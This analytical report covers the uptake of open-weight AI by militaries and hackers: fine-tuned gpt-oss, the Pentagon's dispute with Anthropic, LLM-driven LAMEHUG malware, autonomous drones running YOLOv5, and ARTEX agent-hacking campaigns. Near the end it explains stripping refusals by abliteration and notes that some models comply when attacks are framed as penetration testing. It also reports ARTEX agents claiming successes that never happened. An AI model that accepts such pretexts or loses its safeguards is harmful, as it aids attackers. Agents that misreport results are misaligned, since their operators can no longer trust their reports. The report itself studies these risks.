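OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. By October the start-up EdgeRunner AI had fine-tuned the smaller one for military work, an uptake lag of about two months. However, EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks* calls the result a "research model", and a company's experiment is still far from use by a military unit.

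EdgeRunner used language models to build its training data. One model summarised each military document, a second wrote questions and answers from it, and a third accepted, corrected or rejected each pair, which left 1.6 million records. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, OpenAI's best closed model at the time, on four tests of military knowledge. Both models took each test at three settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner's model won three, GPT-5 won two, and seven were too close to call.

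EdgeRunner advertised this as matching GPT-5, which overstates the results. The cyber test had only 142 questions, so a large difference could still count as a tie. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on that test. Cyber was the only test that an expert wrote without AI help, and EdgeRunner's model did not beat GPT-5 on it at any setting. On questions for combat medics, at the highest setting, it made about 70% more errors than GPT-5. The company keeps the tests secret and publishes only relative scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether either model is usually right.

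EdgeRunner's model most clearly beat GPT-5 on general military knowledge, the subject of its training records. Giving GPT-5 the relevant manual along with the question might well remove that advantage. EdgeRunner's model is still useful to a unit without a connection, because it can run on a local machine and GPT-5 cannot.

The US Army later worked with EdgeRunner directly. Its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center had been developing its own system, CamoGPT, since 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* describes a team of three service members and five contractors. On 18 August 2026 the centre and EdgeRunner announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model fine-tuned on Army data, some of it from CamoGPT. EdgeRunner claims that the model cuts errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*.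 The company did not name the base model in the announcement and said deployment was still to come. It calls the model open-weight, which probably means that the Army can hold the weights itself, since a model trained on restricted Army data is unlikely to be released publicly.

Agencies that did not want to run gpt-oss themselves waited longer. Amazon began offering it, along with Nvidia's Nemotron open models, in its separate cloud for US government customers on 29 April 2026, according to AI Radar's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That was almost nine months after OpenAI published the weights. Amazon advertised the models as "US-based". If American forces will not use the stronger Chinese models, their release gap is longer than the published estimates for the best open models.

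Two days later, on 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks, and it added Oracle the same day. Most of the eight sell closed models or cloud computing. Nvidia and Reflection AI, a start-up that Nvidia backs, were included to supply open models. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, calls open source "a new effort here at the department". It was new as central policy, but an Army research centre had been fine-tuning open models since 2023. Some of the companies were still settling details, and the Pentagon did not say when any model would be available.

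The agreement with Nvidia covers Nemotron, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima. TechSpot reports that the models appeal because they can be inspected and modified for particular defence uses. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". Nvidia benefits when customers run their own models, because it sells the chips on which most downloaded models run. In *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Nvidia says that the software company Palantir will take Nemotron into government systems with no connection to outside networks.

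| Model | Weights published | Agreement with the Pentagon | First documented step towards use |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | None needed | EdgeRunner's research version, October 2025 |
| Nemotron (Nano 9B v2) | August 2025 | 1 May 2026 | Amazon's government cloud, April 2026 |
| Reflection AI's models | No model named | 1 May 2026 | None public |
| EdgeRunner-Camo | Unclear; announced August 2026 | Joint project with the Army | Deployment planned, August 2026 |

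Michael said that people using newer versions of ChatGPT on classified systems liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He had just cut off Anthropic, so he was not a neutral source. Praise for the open models, by contrast, comes mostly from the companies that sell or adapt them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Michael's interest in open models grew out of a dispute over a closed one. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress (Harris and Cho, 2026). Claude became part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence. Analysts gathered satellite and drone images in Maven and used Claude to help identify possible targets and write short briefings for commanders, according to EuroZprávy.cz's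 *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, which cites a BBC report.

In contract talks early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights, or for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The same evening OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

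Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts split over them. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the designation under the first law as "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to Claude after installation. Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

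On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require a hostile motive. It was enough that Claude might fail the military when needed. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reported no ruling on the request by the end of the month.

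The Pentagon was still using Claude months after banning it. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that Maven had finished switching months before. According to the Korean news site iNews24, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether by 5 October, more than a month after its original target.

If Lin's ruling was right about backdoors, Anthropic could not have switched off a copy of Claude running on a classified network. It could only have withheld new versions and support, or declined to renew the contract. A military using downloaded open weights would not face a refusal to renew or a dispute over terms in the middle of an operation.

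The appeals judges worried more about restrictions built into the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Open weights address this fear more directly, because the military can test a fixed copy for refusals and train it to stop refusing, as Scale did with Llama.

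However, the Pentagon mostly replaced Claude with other closed models. Michael said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", since that model's maker might also fall behind the frontier. Buying from several competing vendors solves that problem about as well as using open weights does, and it provides stronger models. The new arrangements also leave vendors with some influence. OpenAI says that its own security-cleared engineers will help the government, with its safety researchers "in the loop". According to Breaking Defense, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. American officials appear to value independence from vendors, but not enough to give up the most capable models.

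### What a download skips

Downloading an open-weight model removes the need for a contract and for the vendor's consent. The contract did little to slow GenAI.mil, since OpenAI had signed before the seven months of engineering began. The vendor's consent mattered a great deal for Claude, but it delayed the Pentagon only because the Pentagon had built its systems around a single vendor. Moving Maven to an open-weight model instead of ChatGPT would have involved much the same reconnecting and testing.

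Agencies that use open models must still do the security work. When Amazon introduced gpt-oss to its government cloud, it told agencies that the computing environment must meet their security and data-residency obligations, however capable the model is. HKU SPACE's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Amazon's post. The rules also cover fine-tuning. EdgeRunner had to work in an Impact Level 5 environment when it trained on restricted Army data, although the weights it was adjusting would have been free to use elsewhere.

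Units in the field are the most likely to gain time from open models. According to Nextgov, OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. No contract for such a model would give these units a working product, and a small model that runs on a laptop may be their only option. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, an official says computing is almost unlimited at headquarters, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". The Army wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune models in the field, which they can do only if they have the weights. It has not publicly identified a combat unit that routinely uses gpt-oss or Nemotron in this way.

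## Open models in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have a stronger reason than the United States to adopt new software quickly, and developers on both sides have built weapons that use open models. In the best-documented cases, though, the models were small, and one was about five years old.

### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned that government bodies were receiving emails from someone posing as a ministry official. The sender had hijacked an email account and attached malware disguised as a PDF. CERT-UA published its findings a week later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*.

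The malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG, gathers information about the victim's computer, copies documents and sends everything to the attackers. It contains descriptions of the necessary commands in ordinary language, which it sends to a language model, and it runs whatever commands come back. Older malware that steals data in this way has the commands written into the program. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight programming model from Alibaba. Google's researchers, who call the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had not previously seen malware query a language model in live operations.

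CERT-UA linked the attack with "moderate" confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. Google was firmer, and said it had seen APT28 using the malware in June. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hackers' tools, also lists LAMEHUG as APT28's, but its entry cites other people's reports and so adds little independent support.

Alibaba published the model's weights in November 2024, about seven months before Google noticed the hackers using it. The uptake lag may be shorter, because the hackers could have started earlier. They also passed over stronger open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which had been available since January. They had little need for a stronger model, since any competent programming model or human programmer can write a short command that lists files. The main benefit of using a model was probably that the commands could differ from one attack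 to the next, which makes them harder for security software to recognise.

Press accounts overstated the malware's abilities. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that hackers could steer it with prompts, but CERT-UA found that the prompts were fixed in the program. The confusion may come from a version that poses as an image generator and asks the victim for prompts while sending its real requests to Qwen in the background. Axios also reported that Google considered the malware "pretty nascent".

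LAMEHUG queried Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, rather than on the attackers' own computers. Hugging Face could therefore cut off the malware's access, and copies already on victims' computers would stop receiving commands. PromptFlux, another malware program, which Google found, depends in the same way on Google's closed Gemini model. Unlike PromptFlux's author, however, APT28 could move its model to its own computer.

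Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence group told Axios that he worried about hackers downloading open models and weakening their guardrails. Scale AI's work on Llama showed that this is possible, but LAMEHUG is not an example, because its developers used the hosted model. Its requests to list files and copy documents also look harmless enough that a model would be unlikely to refuse them.

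### Ukrainian drones

Open models have gone further in drones than in malware. Pilots steer small attack drones by video link, which Russian jammers often break within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target. To get round the jamming, the pilot can pick a target from outside the jammer's range and let software on the drone track it on camera and steer the rest of the way.

Ukrainian developers built most of the algorithms that guide such drones from free models, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which drew on research by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They retrained the models on classified battle footage, often for one type of drone and one sector of the front. This is fine-tuning with images instead of text, and people mark the tanks and other targets in the images used for training.

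CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, explains why the companies prefer small models trained on small datasets. Small models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. Avengers, a Ukrainian defence ministry team, found that several specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model. Avengers keeps a large collection of labelled footage, and vetted companies can train on the relevant part of it inside the ministry's system, without taking the footage away.

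The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a camera and small computer board with guidance software for $50 to $100. Drone pilots find a target, then flip a switch to hand over control. ZIR System's module recognises infantry, vehicles and artillery and can lock on from a kilometre away, but fitting it to a new drone design can take several weeks to a month. This suggests that connecting the software to the aircraft takes longer than obtaining a model. CSIS does not say which base models the two companies used.

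According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right only for pilots who start near 20 per cent. Its interviewees also said highly skilled pilots already hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so they gain much less. The figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the systems, and they count any hit on a tank as a success, even if it misses the weakest point. Even a much smaller improvement would matter to an army short of trained pilots, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less.

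Ukraine was still using few AI-enhanced drones in 2024. It demonstrated drones with machine vision in March, and its forces then began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, half a per cent of the roughly two million drones that Ukraine built that year. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still concluded that such drones could not tell targets apart without human help. The fielding lag was therefore well over a year for the force as a whole, although some units had the technology much earlier.

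### Russian drones

The clearest example of a named open model in a weapon is the Russian V2U attack drone. Ukrainian specialists examined captured V2Us, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that the drone apparently runs a trained version of YOLOv5. The YOLO ("you only look once") models find and label objects in a single pass over a picture, which makes them fast enough for live video. Ultralytics published YOLOv5 in 2020, so the uptake lag was about five years. This is by far the longest lag in any of the cases so far, though the V2U is also the case in which an open model comes closest to choosing whom to attack.

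Bondar concludes that the V2U is probably a fully autonomous weapon. The best evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no communication equipment, so nobody could have steered them after launch. Those intercepted in June and July had modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator might have controlled them.

The evidence about how the V2U drones behave is weaker. In a reported incident in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar interprets this as a decision by the group of drones. But the incident happened before Ukraine recovered the versions with modems, so a human operator may have been involved. Bondar also writes that the software relies on contrast, shape and motion instead of classifying objects. That is odd for YOLOv5, which normally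 sorts objects into categories, so the public description may be incomplete.

The V2U's computer is a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for robots, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. Nvidia said that the modules found in Russian drones were consumer-grade products sold to students, developers and start-ups, according to Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia-powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control*. Bondar's study counted 705 AI-related components in Russian drones, and American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors among them. Sanctions had evidently not stopped Russia from getting these processors. Russia could download YOLOv5 for free, and the hardware to run it was sold commercially.

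Russia's cheaper drones use even simpler software. The Molniya, which volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood, originally cost about $300. Its operator picks a target, and the homing system follows a moving, high-contrast object without identifying it. Bondar does not mention an open model in the Molniya, and tracking of this kind may not need one. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and only 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs about $50,000.

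### Language models in command software

There is less evidence that either army uses open language models in its command software. The summary of CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* states that Russian developers "actively adapt" Mistral, Qwen, Llama and YOLO for military use. But the body of the study reports that Russian specialists rate their military's text-processing technology at 1 to 3 on a nine-point readiness scale, which means early research, and that no certified system is in operation.

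In the study, Bondar expects the armed forces to adopt the tools that Russian civilian developers already use, and infers those tools largely from the job market. More than a third of Russian AI vacancies in 2025 mentioned a technique in which a language model answers from a collection of documents. Start-ups and research groups tend to choose open-weight models, while large companies rely on the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT. This is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it does not show that any headquarters has installed Qwen or Llama. Bondar's 2026 report repeats the claim about military use and adds DeepSeek to the list, but it is not independent confirmation because Bondar wrote both studies.

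Russian officers would have a use for such a model, because more than 55 per cent of their planning time goes into drafting, presenting and approving documents. The command software that Russian units do use, a set of programs called Glaz and Groza, speeds up targeting instead. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, and the software works out its coordinates and the settings for the guns. This has cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to minutes. Nothing in CSIS's description of the software requires a language model.

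Official policy may slow Russia's adoption of foreign models. In November 2025 President Putin said that defence and the security services must rely exclusively on domestically developed AI. It is unclear how strictly Russia will apply this to a fine-tuned copy of Qwen. The armed forces' standard operating system, Astra Linux, is a Russian adaptation of the free Linux system, which is a precedent for a loose reading.

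Ukraine already uses AI on text and speech. A system called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, picks out names and places, and passes the results to Delta, the digital map that Ukrainian commanders share. Its founder told CSIS that it removes 99 per cent of the human labour. Griselda shows that language software is useful in this war, but it cannot be counted as a case of open weights because CSIS doesn't name the models behind it.

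### Useful without being near the frontier

A drone could not run a frontier model on board. Its computer has to analyse about 30 images a second on a chip cheap enough to lose. The largest version of YOLOv5 has fewer than 150 million parameters, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is about 5,000 times larger. Running the model on a distant server would not help much, because the drone would then need the radio link that jammers attack.

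The release gap is therefore a poor measure of how much open models help in this kind of fighting. If open-weight language models had trailed closed ones by three years instead of a few months, the V2U could have worked just as well. On-board recognition depends more on how quickly developers can collect new examples and retrain. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone to train their software to recognise it.

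It is harder to say how much worse off the two armies would have been without open vision models. Russia had alternatives. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, appears to use the same recognition software in its attack drones as in the civilian drones that inspect pipelines. A state-backed centre also gives Russian defence companies a free software platform, Platform-GNS, for training their own recognition models. Small Ukrainian companies probably gained more, because the free models spared them some of the slowest and most expensive work.

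Nearness to the frontier matters more for other military tasks. Russia's AI strategy acknowledges that the country lacks advanced computing and plans to raise national capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030. A Russian headquarters that wanted a strong language model would probably have to start from a foreign open-weight one, and would trail the frontier by as much as the best of those models. The same goes for hackers who want to find and exploit new software flaws, which is much harder than what LAMEHUG did.

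Both armies can download the same vision models, so neither gains a lasting lead from them. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones because Russia can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks. The encryption mostly protects models that the companies have retrained on battle footage Russia does not have.

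## Armed groups and criminal hackers

Attack drone makers can manage with old models, but a criminal hacker might gain a lot from a stronger one, because it could find more ways into more victims' systems. Criminals also don't have to wait for a purchasing office or security authorisation. They can use a model in real attacks the same day they get it working, so an open release should save them more time than it saves an army.

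Most of the public evidence comes from the autumn of 2026 and concerns a program called ARTEX. A Chinese security engineer published it in July as a tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to a language model, and the program sets several AI agents to work on a target. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August.

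### The South Korean breaches

Seven South Korean financial firms reported leaks between 1 and 5 October 2026. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that more than 67,000 people were affected. The stolen data included names, contact details, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. The financial regulator saw no sign that the attacker had taken anything that could be used directly to make unauthorised payments.

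Two firms account for nearly all the victims. Shinhan Bank reported 25,000 and Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). KB Kookmin and Hana, two of South Korea's largest banks, lost the data of only 119 and 89 customers. The attacker reached outlying systems, such as a loan-enquiry service for brokers, but not the banks' core networks.

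In findings published on 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was "likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated", but named no known group. It based this judgement on the attacker's use of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are the better evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, also warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese-language tool in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

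CrowdStrike also found files the attacker had left publicly accessible, including a request for help with a résumé. The personal details in it pointed to someone in Guangdong province. A man who answered a call to the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

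According to the files, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can work with other companies' models. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. The attacker therefore seems to have rented the model, much as the makers of LAMEHUG used a hosted copy of Qwen, although press accounts describe the breaches as the work of a freely available Chinese AI.

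Published weights may still have mattered, because the reseller may have run its own copy of the model instead of passing customers' requests on to DeepSeek. That would have let it sell access without DeepSeek knowing who was using the model. It is unclear from the public accounts which it did.

GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of how soon criminals use a model after its release. Zhipu was due to publish the weights at the end of August, and the campaign ran from late September to early October, so a criminal was using the model within about four to six weeks. The PLA took about as long after R1's release just to issue its first purchase requests for DeepSeek.

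It is less clear how much the AI contributed. Lim thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet that AI now made hacking easy "even for those without special skills", but the police had not yet established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. CrowdStrike's files later confirmed that the attacker used AI, but they can't show how far the same person would have got without it.

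A second South Korean case may be much larger. Police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The gang reportedly took about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, which would be more than 120 times the number of people affected by the bank breaches. The account is brief and does not name the model, so the case deserves caution until the police publish more.

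### The attacks in 14 countries

CrowdStrike reported a larger ARTEX campaign on 29 October, but the attacker was Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China. The group began using the tool on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the next eleven days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. The tool ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

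CrowdStrike's report confirmed activity inside nine organisations. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes intrusions CrowdStrike inferred with moderate confidence. The campaign therefore succeeded against between 4% and 70% of its targets, depending on the standard of proof.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a hacker working by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500. ARTEX works by trial and error, so more commands do not mean proportionately more successes. The security company Check Point found that ARTEX's agents ran large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars but still failed and sometimes reported successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far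 Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026).

The spies and the bank attacker used the same free program and the same developer's models within weeks of each other, so a government's hackers and a lone criminal had similar tools. But Vapor Panda also had its own malware, data that had leaked from a target years earlier, and an operator who stepped in to direct the agents at decision points, none of which comes with a downloaded model.

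| Campaign | Attacker | Models named | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms, September to October | Probably one Chinese-speaking criminal | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Grok | 7 firms, about 67,000 people |
| South Korean gang | Seven people under arrest | None | Over 90 organisations, 8.2 million records |
| Vapor Panda, from 17 October | Espionage group linked to China | DeepSeek and one unidentified | Over 200 targets, 9 to 140 compromised |
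| Customers of the software company ConnectWise, October | Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | None | Over 2,250 targets, at least 162 compromised |

Other criminals have started using ARTEX. Google's threat analysts have seen extortion crews using it since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. India's computer emergency team warned on 4 November of a group that was using it against financial and cryptocurrency businesses. The security company Censys counted 1,465 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. About 650 of them had identical set-ups and may belong to one or two operators. Some of the others probably belong to legitimate testers.

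The FBI's notice of 13 November explains why these users favour Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' systems the FBI examined, because they were cheap and capable enough and showed no "observable guardrails" when the user described the work as penetration testing. The bank attacker had the stronger GLM-5.3 but gave most of the work to a cheaper model. The release gap on cyber tests is therefore a poor guide to these attacks, which mostly relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

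The FBI also believes that ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. But Rohit Nambiar, one of the Google analysts, called the activity in Google's report a "warning shot" from unsophisticated attackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge. The two views are compatible, because a tool that lets unskilled people attempt many attacks will produce a lot of clumsy ones, and even a clumsy attack can compromise the data of 67,000 people.

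### What it takes to run a large model

Criminals rent models partly because the strongest ones need expensive computers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up 753 gigabytes of memory when each parameter is stored in 8 bits, or one byte. Storing them in 4 bits halves that to about 377 gigabytes but reduces accuracy somewhat. The computer also needs working memory for the text the model is processing, and an agent with a long record of its own actions needs a lot of it.

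| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (used in LAMEHUG) | 32 billion | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB |

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.3 would need at least ten of them at 8 bits and five at 4 bits. People usually rent or buy these chips in servers of eight, so the 8-bit version would need two servers and the 4-bit version one.

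Prices change often, so this comparison assumes round numbers of $3 an hour to rent one chip and $30,000 to buy it. Renting an eight-chip server for eleven days, the length of Vapor Panda's reported campaign, would cost about $6,300. Buying the eight chips would cost $240,000, not including the rest of the server, electricity and cooling. Even without those extra costs, buying would become cheaper than renting only after almost 14 months of continuous use.

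Most attackers do not need a whole server. They can pay a service per request, which spreads the cost of its machines over many customers, or make someone else pay. Amazon found a large campaign in October and early November in which attackers used stolen access keys to pay for AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

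A small group could probably run GLM-5.3 on two high-end Apple desktop computers, which would be a cheaper way to own a large model. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is slightly bigger, can run on that hardware. The setup would be slow, however. Vapor Panda's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, which would take 16 days to read at an assumed 1,000 tokens a second. The real delay could be much shorter, because much of that input was probably repeated text that well-designed software does not have to process again. Even so, a desktop would struggle to run dozens of intrusions at once.

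Smaller models are the realistic option for anyone who needs to work offline or leave no trace with a provider. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits on one gaming graphics card. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models of that size trail the frontier by up to a year. They can still write code, translate and summarise. They are also cheaper to modify. According to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing, and fine-tuning a model a twenty-fifth of the size should cost far less.

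Some hackers seem to want to run models themselves. Genians, a South Korean security company, found indications that the North Korean state hacking group Kimsuky had experimented with local language models. Kimsuky works for a government, though, and experimenting with models does not show that they improved its attacks.

Open weights therefore help criminals mainly by saving time. They do not bring criminals closer to the frontier than a well-connected army gets. The NSA has used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, which no criminal could simply order. In October, the best model a criminal could legally download was six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and the models attackers preferred were weaker still.

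### Armed groups

There is much less evidence about jihadist groups, the Houthis, drug cartels and insurgents. Investigators have not publicly linked any of the campaigns above to these groups. Part of the reason may be that security companies examine their customers' networks, where they can see hacking but not an insurgent translating a manual on a laptop. Armed groups also don't publish tenders or journal articles, which supplied most of the evidence about the PLA.

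Propaganda and translation are the most likely uses. Islamic State supporters have circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, but they could have made these with commercial services rather than a downloaded model. A new open-weight model close to the frontier would add little, since older and smaller models already translate and write well enough. The benefit of a local copy would be that no company could close the user's account or give the records to the police.

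There seems to be no well-documented public case in which an open-weight language model made an armed group more dangerous by helping it with weapons or attack planning, though intelligence agencies may know more. There are also reasons to expect a modest effect. A group with experienced bomb-makers or former soldiers has little need of a chatbot's advice. Groups also need materials, money and safe places to work, which a model does not provide.

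Drones are the more plausible route. The free vision models that Russian and Ukrainian developers adapted are small enough for a cheap onboard computer, and an armed group that already flies attack drones could download them too. It would still need engineers to connect the software to the aircraft and labelled footage of its targets. A group with a state sponsor, as the Houthis have in Iran, might find it easier to ask for finished weapons.

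Armed groups could also hack for money. If the FBI is right about how little skill ARTEX requires, an insurgent group could copy the South Korean attacker, or pay someone like him, without learning to build anything. Under Michael Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread, this would be cheap and organisationally easy, because a few people can do it without changing how the rest of the group fights. No public case shows an armed group trying it.

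### Open models in defence

Defenders can download the same models. After American models declined to help Hugging Face investigate its July 2026 break-in, the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Zhipu had published a month earlier, on its own machines. Automatic filters may be unable to tell an investigator's request from an attacker's, because the investigator has to show the model malicious code and records of the attack. Running the model in-house also kept the evidence, which can include passwords and customers' data, inside the company.

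This is a single case, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because its business is hosting them. Developers of closed models could also solve the problem by giving vetted investigators a less restricted version, as Anthropic did for its Mythos Preview partners. But a company under attack needs help within hours and may not have arranged such access beforehand. Refusals also hurt honest users more than attackers, who can switch to a model that accepts their explanation, as the FBI says many already have.

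Easy access to such tools might also help defenders, including the South Korean banks. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won, about $92 million, on information security in the previous year, but the attacker got in through services that receive less attention than the main banking systems. A bank could use an open model to test those services regularly at little cost, and the developer of ARTEX says the program was meant for such testing.

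Once a bank finds a weakness, somebody still has to repair it, sometimes at a supplier that the bank does not control. ARTEX leaves many traces, including its own name in files and accounts, so a watchful defender has a good chance of noticing it. The FBI is worried about speed, because some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. A security team that needs a day to approve a response would be too late, even if it used the same model as the attackers.

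## Running a model without its developer's oversight

The hackers who rented DeepSeek's models depended on the company running the servers, which could have monitored them or cut them off. A military that runs downloaded weights on its own network does not depend on such a company.

### What the developer no longer does

Developers of closed models can scan what customers ask. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same people had used a downloaded model, its developer could not have banned them or learned from what they did.

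Developers of closed models train them to refuse some requests and also run separate filters that check requests and answers. The filters stay on the developer's servers, so a download never includes them. The trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them. In one method, abliteration, a user finds and cancels the pattern in the weights by which a model recognises harmful requests. With free tools, this takes minutes for a small model. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested how consistently models refuse to help terrorists and found that open and closed models scored about the same. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97 out of 100, and its abliterated copy scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

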